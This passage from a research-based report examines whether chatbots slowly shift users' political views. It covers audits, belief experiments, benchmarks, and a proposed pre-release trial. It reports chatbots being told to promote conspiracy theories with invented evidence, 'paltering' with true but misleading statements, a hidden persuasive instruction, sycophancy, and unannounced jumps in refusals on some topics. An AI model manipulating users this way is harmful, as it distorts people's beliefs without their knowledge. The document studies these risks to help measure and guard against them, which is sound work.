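The size of the increase may partly reflect the simulated users' instructions to keep defending their position for all five turns. The researchers also adapted 5,376 real debates from the website Debate.org, in which people argued with each other and sometimes changed the subject or narrowed a claim. The models agreed much less in these conversations than with the simulated users, and 63% of their last replies challenged the user. The political gap remained, with final adoption at 39% for left-leaning users and 16% for right-leaning ones.

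The gap also depended on training data. Elbouanani and colleagues trained two copies of one model further, one on Wikipedia articles and the other on the matching articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. The left-leaning users' advantage was 13.1 points in the Wikipedia copy and −1.2 points, practically no gap, in the Grokipedia copy. A company that changes its chatbot's training data could therefore change how the chatbot treats different users without intending to change its politics.

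### Repeating an audit over time

Chatbots can change faster than researchers publish. Bruinsma and colleagues finished collecting answers on 12 August 2026, and their paper is dated 29 September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 between those dates. Companies may also adjust an existing model or its standing instructions without announcing it.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that automatically reruns the same test. It asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat passages from Wikipedia on 421 topics and records how often they refuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

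Some changes were unannounced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel. The following month, GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion medication while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on the subject. Danaë Metaxa, who helped build the system, and Engler report that GPT-5's refusals returned to their usual level a week later. The timing may be a coincidence, and Metaxa and Engler say that such data can't prove what caused a change.

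Frequent testing also produces false alarms. AI Watchman groups its topics into 52 categories. If researchers compared each category with the previous week's results every week for a year, they would make 52 × 52 = 2,704 comparisons for each model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 135 would look significant even if nothing had changed. Auditors can reduce false alarms by repeating a surprising test before reporting it, or by setting a stricter threshold.

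AI Watchman measures only refusals, so it would miss a model that repeats every passage faithfully but favours one side in its own answers. Researchers could run a test for slant on the same schedule, but they would need to use the same model to judge the answers throughout. If a company updates the judging model halfway through the year, the scores may change even if the chatbot's answers do not. Researchers who save every answer could have a new model rate the old and new ones together.

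Such an archive would be most useful to researchers running a long panel survey. If Ruth's commitment to equality changes between 2026 and 2030, they will want to know which way her chatbot's answers leaned in each of those years. They can't ask a past version the questions once the company has withdrawn it, and the chatbot's stored memories about her may have changed too.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

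Simulated users can hold thousands of long conversations at little cost, which makes them useful for finding out what a chatbot writes. Changes in the simulated users' own opinions may not predict changes in real people's, though using them as a forecast would avoid recruiting thousands of volunteers and waiting months for follow-up surveys.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* They drew on an earlier experiment in which people rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. They gave 12 language models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these participants and took each model through the same steps.

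The models were poor substitutes for the participants they represented. Even the best model's initial ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the participants' own. The models generally changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes were only weakly related to those of the matching participants.

Ratings from 11 of the 12 models followed the group more closely than people's ratings did. The correlation between distance from the group and later movement was about 0.32 for human participants and averaged 0.47 for the six models that answered without a separate reasoning step. A simulation using such models would probably exaggerate how easily users change their minds.

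Richer profiles might improve the predictions. Proma and colleagues point to a study that built simulations from interviews with about 1,000 people and predicted their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. But predicting a stable answer is different from predicting how it will change. The 12 models tested were openly available, and stronger models may do better. However, participants in this experiment saw other people's ratings, not a chatbot's arguments, so even perfect predictions wouldn't have shown that the models could predict a chatbot's influence.

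Months of use are also hard to simulate. How much of a chatbot's effect lasts depends on what people hear from friends, read in the news and forget between conversations. A simulated user has none of these experiences unless the researchers invent them, so its rate of forgetting would be an assumption, and the accumulation model depends on that rate.

### From measured slant to changed views

Even a precise audit measures only what a chatbot writes. The effect on users also depends on which answers they read and how they respond.

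Anthropic's test and the Swedish study count every issue equally, regardless of how often users ask about it. Suppose a chatbot leans one point to the left on ten of an audit's 100 issues and not at all on the rest. With equal weighting, the audit's average slant would be 0.1 points. But if half of users' political questions concern those ten issues, the average slant in the answers they read is 0.5 points. If only 1% of the questions do, it is 0.01 points. Researchers could use companies' conversation records to weight the issues by how often people ask about them.

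Weighting wouldn't show how readers respond. A slanted account of a strike Ruth has never heard of may give her a first opinion, while an equally slanted answer about abortion may leave her view unchanged. Doubling the slant might double the effect, or make the slant so obvious that she dismisses the answer.

Experiments on readers can't provide a fixed rate for converting a chatbot's score on a bias audit into its influence on users' politics. The effect that Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's history summaries, for example, applies to particular texts that people read once. Nobody has measured how the effect changes as the slant in a chatbot's everyday answers increases, so a company that halves its audit score can't assume that it has halved its chatbot's influence.

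## Telling learning from undue influence

In January, Ruth wants Congress to abolish the federal estate tax because she thinks it will take part of her mother's house. While helping her sort her mother's papers, the chatbot mentions that the tax applies only to estates worth many millions of dollars. By December, she wants to keep the tax. A large trial could correctly show that the chatbot had moved people like Ruth to the left, but Ruth changed her mind because she learned something true.

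A company could prevent such shifts by training its chatbot to leave users' views unchanged. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt object in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that this might lead a model to stop people from changing their minds even when they want to. A chatbot could most easily satisfy such a rule by leaving out the threshold.

Researchers therefore need a way to separate learning from undue influence. They could ask whether a user's beliefs became more accurate, whether the change resembles those that follow balanced deliberation, or whether the user would endorse the change after learning how it happened. Ruth's change of mind can pass one of these tests and fail another.

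### Whether beliefs became more accurate

Ruth passes the accuracy test because she was wrong about her mother's house and now isn't. Researchers can apply this test to many people by asking them factual questions before and after they use a chatbot.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the first trial, 1,147 participants researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Everyone rated 16 statements, half of them true and half false, before and after the research. The two topics that each person hadn't researched served as a comparison.

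Doing research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports much the same from two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People using ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people using Google.

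The British result is less precise than the paper's title suggests. On the scale of the statistical model, participants' research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they argue that the tools are equivalent because their interval covers that whole range. To show equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside the range. The data are also consistent with chatbots teaching people roughly a third less than search, or half more.

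After researching a topic, participants also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, again by similar amounts with either tool. Researchers who compared chatbot users only with people who did no research might have attributed this shift to the chatbot. The facts people found on these four topics may have favoured progressive positions, or chatbots and websites may share a political lean, which would be unsurprising because much of a chatbot's training text comes from the web. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

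Accuracy also can't settle disputes about values. Suppose Ruth's brother has always known about the threshold and wants to abolish the tax anyway, because he thinks parents should be free to leave their children whatever they have earned. He and Ruth could agree on every relevant fact, such as how much the tax raises and whether it discourages saving, and still disagree about how much equality matters compared with the freedom of families. If a year of conversations changed the weight Ruth gives to each, a factual quiz wouldn't detect the change.

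### True statements that mislead

A chatbot can also mislead people without telling them anything false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

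The table shows the average change in belief, in points. In every row except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
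| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Arguing for the truth gave the chatbots no consistent advantage in changing average belief. Unlike the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from GPT-4o failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to do so accurately. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, or between 7 and 8 points, although only about 6% of its checkable claims were clearly false.

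Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot could do this by telling a user about three real families who sold a farm to pay the estate tax, without mentioning how few families ever pay it. Checking each sentence would find no errors, so researchers would have to check the conclusion the user drew, for instance by asking how many estates he thinks the tax affects.

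### What balanced deliberation would have done

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens about policy proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

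*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls as a standard for judging chatbots' influence. It is somewhat reassuring if conversations with a chatbot move people's opinions in the same directions as deliberation does. If they move opinions in the opposite directions, someone should find out why. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which opinions are right.

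The benchmark uses four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants and 65 proposals. One poll covered taxes and benefits, one climate and energy, and one voting. The fourth, the Meta Community Forum, was about how AI chatbots should behave and included more than half of the proposals.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. Participants rated their support for each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

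To score the models, the researchers calculated the average change in support for each proposal and tested whether it was associated with the change in the original poll. They found an association for both the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). Chance alone would seldom produce such associations, but the p-values don't show how closely the two sets of changes matched.

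The researchers found no association among people who talked about travel, and conclude that discussing the topic caused the match. That is plausible, but the travel group was a third the size of the discussion group, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there.

A chatbot can score well even when its effects differ greatly from those of deliberation. Suppose deliberation changes average support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot changes it by +3, 0 and −3. The correlation is perfect, although the chatbot moved people three times as far. The score also doesn't measure the spread of opinion. In the polls on US policy, deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason, since a chatbot may contradict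 people less than their political opponents would, but they didn't test this.

The benchmark isn't ideal for judging Ruth, even though one of its five tax proposals is to repeal the estate tax. She would have read in the first survey's question, before any deliberation, that the tax applied to individual fortunes of at least $11 million. She might have changed her mind before answering, and the poll would then have recorded no change. Even if deliberation had moved most participants against repeal, that wouldn't show that Ruth had good reasons for moving the same way. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

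### Who decides what is balanced

Critics could object that deliberative polls reflect the choices of their organizers, who select the proposals, write the briefing materials and invite the experts. A briefing on the estate tax that opens with the concentration of wealth may lead to a different result from one that opens with family farms, even if both contain the same facts. The benchmark would then measure whether chatbots share the organizers' idea of balance. The poll on chatbots carries the name of Meta, which makes one of the six models tested.

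Hewitt and colleagues accept that no process is free of bias and that nobody can choose briefing materials from a neutral standpoint. They reply that the procedure is designed to limit bias at every step and doesn't favour a political side in advance. They add that developers shouldn't train models to maximize the score, because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They regard a score near or below zero as a reason to investigate.

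This reply works if the benchmark is used only as a warning. It is weaker if a company cites a good score as evidence that its chatbot's influence is legitimate, because then any bias in the polls matters much more. Repeating a poll with different organizers and a new sample would show how far the results depend on who runs it. For now, Kroner Dale and colleagues must assume that people in another random sample would have changed their minds in roughly the same way.

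A chatbot conversation also lacks much of what makes deliberation legitimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists access to relevant information, a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard, and an exchange aimed at the common good. Ruth may get the information from a chatbot, but she won't exchange views with her neighbours, including those who would pay the tax.

### Whether the user would endorse the change

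The endorsement test is whether Ruth would stand by her new opinion if she knew how she came to hold it. Tarsney (2024) proposes a similar standard in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. By this standard, a chatbot's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and time to think). The standard is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that definitions based on an intention to trick people don't fit a system whose manipulative influence nobody planned.

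Endorsement also covers cases that the other tests miss. If the chatbot had won Ruth over to the estate tax with an invented story about a billionaire who paid nothing, but left her factual beliefs about the tax correct, her opinion might still match the result of a deliberative poll. She would probably object, though, if she found out that the story was invented. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) would call this deception a process harm, because it bypasses a person's reasoning whatever the outcome.

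The conspiracy experiments came close to testing this. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, people whose chatbot had argued against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their new opinions persisted. Both results are what one would hope for, but the correction supplied new evidence as well as revealing the deception, so the experiments don't show what people would do if they learned only where their opinion came from.

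Experiments that warn some participants about persuasion can isolate the effect of knowing about it, although these participants learn of it beforehand. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in political attitudes. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory that participants believed, and found that telling them it would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the disclosure and 10.9 without it, and a halving of the effect is unlikely given the data. Forbidding the AI to use facts and reasoned argument reduced the fall to 3.8 points.

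Perhaps people discount a political argument when they know its purpose, but accept good evidence regardless of who supplies it. But the two warnings were worded differently, and only one mentioned selective information. A warned person may also dismiss sound arguments, so the halving doesn't mean that half of the political change was undue.

Measuring people's satisfaction with a chatbot can't replace asking whether they endorse its influence on their views. In the first two conspiracy experiments, participants rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as having stronger arguments than the one that opposed it, and as no more biased.

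A slow change in values is harder to judge because the person judging it has already been changed by it. If a year of slanted answers has made Ruth care more about equality, she may approve of the slant in December because it worked, even though she might have objected in January. Researchers could record participants' earlier judgments by describing several kinds of influence before the study, such as always hearing one side's case first, and asking which they would accept. Those judgments aren't automatically right, since people often come to value things they once dismissed.

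### When everyone moves the same way

Even if every user's change passed all three tests, the combined effect could still be a concern. For example, the leading chatbots might all answer questions about the estate tax accurately and give both sides, but begin with the concentration of wealth. Some users would be persuaded by this, keep their new opinion after learning about the order, and defend it well. Beginning with the freedom of families would have been just as reasonable and would have persuaded other users. No individual user would have grounds for complaint, but a few companies would have shifted a national debate through a choice that voters never discussed.

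Shared sources also make a group's mistakes harder to correct. When people estimate something factual, such as how much a tax would raise, their separate errors tend to cancel out. If *n* people make errors with the same variance *σ*², and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of the average error = *σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*]

If 1,000 people make independent errors, each with variance *σ*², the variance of their average error is *σ*²/1,000. If using the same chatbot raises the correlation between their errors to just 0.1, that variance rises to about *σ*²/10, so their average is no more accurate than that of ten people with independent errors.

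Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models influenced people, which they consider encouraging. The result does ease the fear that one company's chatbot has an unusual political effect. It may also mean that someone who switches chatbots for a second opinion will be moved in much the same direction. But the comparison was fairly weak, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so it may have missed differences between the models.

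When people's views shift in the same direction, that doesn't prove anything is wrong. Thousands of people who feared the tax would affect their mother's house would all move the same way on learning the threshold. Researchers could check whether learning explains the shift by looking separately at people who knew the relevant facts before the conversations began. If their support for the tax rises just as much, correcting mistakes about those facts can't be the main explanation, and the chatbot's emphasis becomes a more likely one.

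People's opinions can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. In DeliberationBench, the spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on the ten-point scale after the chatbot conversations, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Ten minutes with a chatbot may be too short to reveal a loss of variety, which would more plausibly come from millions of people consulting the same few models for years.

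## A trial that a laboratory or regulator could run before release

Before replacing its chatbot's model, a company could give the new version to a random half of a group of volunteers, keep the rest on the current one, and check a few months later whether the two groups' politics differ. The main rules and company policies on AI persuasion don't require such a trial. They mostly cover what a model writes or how someone might misuse it.

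### What companies must do now

European law sets extra duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

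Companies that sign the Code must assess their models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It gives particular attention to influence over several turns of a conversation that people can't reasonably detect. A slow political shift could fit that description, but "strategic" suggests intent, so an unplanned slant might not count. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) argues that the wording on democratic processes is too abstract to act on and that the Code should name concrete threats to elections.

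The Code allows a long trial but doesn't require one. Companies must keep monitoring a model after release, and the suggested methods include collecting user feedback and supporting independent research on the model's effects, but companies don't have to question the same people repeatedly. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations before release. That minimum is half the length of an eight-week trial.

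The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, but that its conditions are hard to meet. One condition is significant harm, and an average shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would probably not qualify.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats manipulation as a form of misuse. It sets a threshold, which the company calls exploratory, for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes an experiment that compares explicit and non-explicit steering by an AI with a baseline that uses no AI. Researchers measure participants' attitudes and behaviour afterwards, then debrief them. The company says it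 bases its manipulation tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on such evaluations. Of the approaches described here, this is the closest to the trial needed to detect a slow shift, but because it ends with a debriefing, it can't show whether an effect lasts or builds up.

OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside its main safety framework, through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, does cover harmful manipulation, but it defines no risk levels for it, as it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation before it. That makes sense for influence operations, because investigators can look for suspicious accounts,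 but monitoring wouldn't reveal a slight lean in the answers that millions of ordinary users receive.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Agencies can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as answers to pairs of political prompts. These tests examine what a model writes, and vendors don't have to measure any effect on users. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

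### The steps in order

The protocol below compares a candidate model with the one it would replace. Some of the steps can overlap.

| Step | Time needed | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Audit both models | Days | Where their answers differ politically |
| Replay past conversations | One or two weeks | How often users would meet those differences |
| Short trial | A few days, with surveys one and three months later | How much the differences move people who meet them, and how fast the effect fades |
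| Main trial | 8 to 12 weeks | The effect of ordinary use |
| Follow-up | 12 more weeks | How much of that effect remains |
| Comparison after release | A year or more | Whether a small effect keeps growing |

The audit should include long conversations and accounts with stored memories. Researchers should use its results to choose the survey subjects and to predict which way people's views will move. They should publish these predictions before they recruit anyone.

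For the replay, researchers resubmit consenting users' old messages to both models, much as Velez and colleagues did. Only the first answer in each conversation gives a clean comparison. Ruth wrote her second message in response to the current model's first answer, and she might have asked something else after reading the candidate's.

The replay can show whether a long trial is worth running. Suppose only 10% of users would see a noticeably different political answer within eight weeks. For the average to shift by 0.05 SD, each of them would have to move by 0.5 SD, more than the 0.36 SD produced by the openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week trial, so a long trial would almost certainly find nothing. If 80% of users would see such answers, each would need to move by only about 0.06 SD, which is much more plausible. Researchers should also count everyday advice that rests on different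 assumptions about society, or they will underestimate exposure.

In the short trial, people ask either the candidate or the current model political questions taken from real conversations. Neither model is instructed to persuade. Some people have one session and others several, so researchers can see whether the effects accumulate. Another small group has an openly persuasive conversation. If the survey can't detect a change even in that group, its failure to detect one from the candidate isn't reassuring.

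### Eight to twelve weeks of ordinary use

In the main trial, volunteers keep their usual accounts and the company switches a random half of them to the candidate model. Nobody learns which version they have. The researchers pay volunteers for answering surveys, not for using the chatbot, because paying for conversations would change how much political content they see. The company keeps both models and their standing instructions fixed until the trial ends.

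Before the switch, everyone answers the main questions several times over a few weeks. The researchers then sort people into small blocks with similar views and habits, and randomize within each block so that one group doesn't by chance start out more conservative or use the chatbot much more. Velez and colleagues used 158 blocks of 20 people, matched on their earlier opinion of basic income, their use of the platform and their trust in it.

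After the final survey, both groups should use the current model until the follow-up is over. If the company moved everyone to the candidate model instead, the comparison group's views could shift too, and the gap between the groups could close even if the first group's shift had not faded.

A survey twelve weeks after the exposure is more useful than one after four because it better distinguishes the accumulation model's two cases, in which the effect either keeps fading or 40% of it is permanent. With a weekly push of 0.02 SD, a trial as large as the one by Velez and colleagues would have a good chance of telling these cases apart after twelve weeks but not after four. The researchers should commit in advance to running both surveys, regardless of the first result.

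### What to measure

The main outcome should be participants' answers to questions about broad values, such as equality and limited government, with several statements for each value. The surveys should also cover eight to ten policy issues, the number that *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* suggests, including some on which the audit found a difference and some on which it did not. If people move only on the issues where the answers differed, their attitudes have changed. If they also move on the other issues and on the value questions, a change in values becomes a better explanation.

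Researchers also need to know whether people have become more extreme or more certain. Comparing the spread of answers in the two groups is not a very sensitive test of this. With 2,566 people split evenly and answers that follow a bell curve, the minimum detectable difference in spread is about 8%. If everyone moved 0.05 SD further from the middle, the spread would grow by only about 4%.

A better measure would be a signed score that is positive when a person moves further in the direction they already leaned. If this score is as precise as the attitude measure in the eight-week trial, the same number of people would be just enough to detect a movement of 0.05 SD. The surveys should ask about confidence separately.

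Shorter sets of questions can cover party identity, intention to vote, factual knowledge and whether the chatbot seemed biased.

If researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. They should name one or two main outcomes in advance, such as average values and the signed score, and apply stricter thresholds to the rest. Velez and colleagues applied stricter thresholds to their questions about the platform using Holm's method, in which the strongest result in a group must meet the strictest threshold and the threshold is relaxed for each weaker result.

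### What would count as passing

To show that its model is safe, a company needs to show that any effect is small, which calls for an equivalence test. Reporting no significant difference isn't enough, because a trial with 50 people would probably produce that result even if the model had a large effect.

Researchers choose a margin, for example 0.05 SD in either direction. They then test whether the effect is below +0.05 SD and whether it is above −0.05 SD, each at the 5% level. The candidate passes both tests if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

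The hidden instruction in the eight-week trial would have failed. Its effect was small, but the 90% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD, so the trial couldn't show that the effect was below 0.05 SD.

The researchers should say in advance what will follow from each result:

- If the interval lies inside the margin, the trial gives no reason to delay the release.
- If the interval lies entirely outside the margin, the company holds the model back and looks for the cause.
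- If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the researchers recruit more people or the company limits the release while they learn more.

A large shift should lead to an investigation before anyone rejects the model, because users may have moved after learning something true.

The size of the margin is a judgment that statistics can't settle. On a question that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.05 SD changes the result by about 2 percentage points. That could decide a close election, though it may seem negligible for a single policy. By the same conversion, the effect of Fox News on the Republican vote, 0.4 to 0.7 points, corresponds to roughly 0.01 to 0.02 SD. Anyone who considers that effect important should want a margin well below 0.05 SD. The margin should be the same for shifts to the left and to the right, and the researchers should fix it before seeing any data so that a company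 can't choose one that its model happens to meet.

### How many people the trial needs

The eight-week trial provides a starting point, with a standard error of 0.018 SD from 2,566 respondents. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so

people needed = 2,566 × (0.018 / required standard error)²

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level if the effect's true size is about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for 80% power). With 2,566 people, the standard error is 0.018 SD, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would require a standard error of about 0.007 SD, and therefore about 16,300 people.

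The equivalence test needs a slightly larger multiple of the standard error. The estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each edge of the margin. If the true effect is zero, the estimate falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero in 80% of trials. The margin must therefore extend about 2.93 standard errors on each side of zero, which requires about 2,850 people for a margin of 0.05 SD.

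The table also shows how many people would have to start the trial if 81% answered the final survey, as in the eight-week trial.

| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | People who answer | People who start |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.05 SD | 2,566 | 3,160 |
| Detect an effect of 0.02 SD | 16,300 | 20,100 |
| Show that the effect is within ±0.05 SD, if it is really zero | 2,850 | 3,500 |
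| Show that the effect is within ±0.05 SD, if it is really 0.02 | 5,700 | 7,100 |

The last row may be the most realistic for planning, because two models rarely have exactly the same effect. A company that assumed a true effect of zero and recruited only 2,850 people would run a high risk of an inconclusive result.

These numbers assume that the new trial has two groups of nearly equal size and an outcome as predictable as opinions on basic income were. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each person's opinion, which let them remove most of the ordinary variation between people. Without this adjustment, they would have needed roughly 12,000 people for the same precision. A value measure with many questions may be more predictable than a three-question scale about one policy, or it may be less predictable over a longer period. Researchers could check this with the baseline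 surveys and revise the target before the trial starts.

The six-month study proposed in *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* would be too small to find effects of this size. It would have three groups, so comparing any two would involve only 400 to 600 people. The minimum detectable effect would be about 0.13 SD with 400 people and 0.10 SD with 600. The extra months would help only if the effect grew to about three times the size found in the eight-week trial.

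Outside researchers would struggle to recruit 16,300 people. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and got 2,566 respondents. At that rate, recruiting 16,300 would require emailing about 32 million people, but the voter files of their three states contain only 13.1 million email addresses. A chatbot company could invite its own users instead. Paying 20,100 people $10 for each of five surveys would cost about $1 million.

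### Keeping some users on the old model

An effect small enough to pass the trial at eight weeks may still grow. If the trial found a shift of 0.05 SD at eight weeks, the shift after a year would be 0.06 SD or 0.24 SD in the two cases of the accumulation model. To rule out a one-year shift above 0.05 SD in the second case, researchers would need a margin of about 0.01 SD at eight weeks, which takes some 64,000 people. It would cost less to wait for the effect to grow and measure it then.

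When a company releases a new model, it could ask for volunteers and keep a random half of them on the old one for a year. Surveys of their political values every few months would show whether the gap between the two groups widens, levels off or closes. This would be the first randomized evidence on chatbot use over a period long enough for values to change.

Many people assigned to the old model will want the new one, and some will get it through a second account. If a fifth of the old-model group does this and responds to the new model as everyone else does, the measured difference will be 80% of the true one. Detecting a true effect of 0.02 SD would then take about 25,500 people instead of 16,300. Participants should be free to switch openly and keep answering the surveys, and the researchers would still count them in their original group.

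Both groups must receive security fixes and corrections to dangerous answers. If the new model proves much better at something important, such as recognizing a medical emergency, the company should end the comparison early.

### When models change faster than trials finish

The main trial and its follow-up take 20 to 24 weeks, and the company may want to release a newer version before they finish. It could base the release on the survey at the end of the main trial and use the follow-up results to decide whether to change the model later. In that case, it would have to keep the participants on the current model while everyone else moved to the new one.

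If a new version's answers in the audit and the replay closely match those of the tested version, the company could reasonably rely on the earlier trial's result for a limited time. The European Code allows a similar shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This condition makes sense for an ability such as designing weapons, but two equally capable models can lean in opposite political directions. To assess political influence, the company would have to compare what the models write.

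The results of a slow trial would still be useful after release. OpenAI plans to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models in Europe, and trial results could inform that decision.

### When both versions share a slant

If the candidate and the current model lean the same way, the trial will find no difference between them. Small shifts could also add up across releases. If each new model shifts its users by 0.02 SD compared with the previous one, every release could pass, but the total could reach 0.10 SD after five. Auditors should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older model as well as with its predecessor, and the company should set a limit on the total shift.

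A third group in the trial could reveal a slant that both versions share. In the six-month proposal, one group uses the chatbot with a standing instruction to present several perspectives, separate facts from values and admit uncertainty. A comparison with this group would show any additional shift from the ordinary version, but it would also depend on the researchers' own idea of balance.

A group without a chatbot would avoid that problem, but its members would know which group they were in, and regular users who agreed to give up their chatbot for months might be unusual. Either kind of third group would raise the number of participants needed for the basic equivalence test from 2,850 to about 4,300.

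### When people use several chatbots

Ruth might use the candidate for work and ask another company's chatbot about politics. If participants have 40% of their political conversations with other chatbots, and the effect is proportional to use, the trial will measure about 60% of the effect the candidate would have if they used no other chatbot.

The smaller figure matters for a decision about one release, because people will go on using several chatbots afterwards. But if every company tests only its own model, each model could pass while all of them together shift the public's political values in the same direction. A regulator could add up the results if the companies used the same questions and timing. The surveys should also ask which other chatbots people used, and for what.

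### Whether telling people weakens the effect

Participants in an ethical trial must know that researchers are studying their politics, and that knowledge may make them harder to influence. The best evidence so far comes from two experiments by Orchinik and Rand, in which a short warning about AI persuasion cut the change in political attitudes by about half (95% interval 37% to 60%). The first used GPT-4.1 to try to change 1,992 people's minds about housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 to try to change 1,216 people's minds about one of fifteen political questions.

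In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. Researchers therefore can't assume that vague wording in a consent form will solve the problem. The warning didn't clearly reduce people's general trust in AI, so a trial that measured only trust could miss the warning's effect.

If taking part in a trial halved the chatbot's influence, a shift of 0.05 SD among ordinary users would appear as 0.025 SD among participants. To rule out that shift, researchers would have to halve their margin, which would raise the number of people needed from 2,850 to about 11,400.

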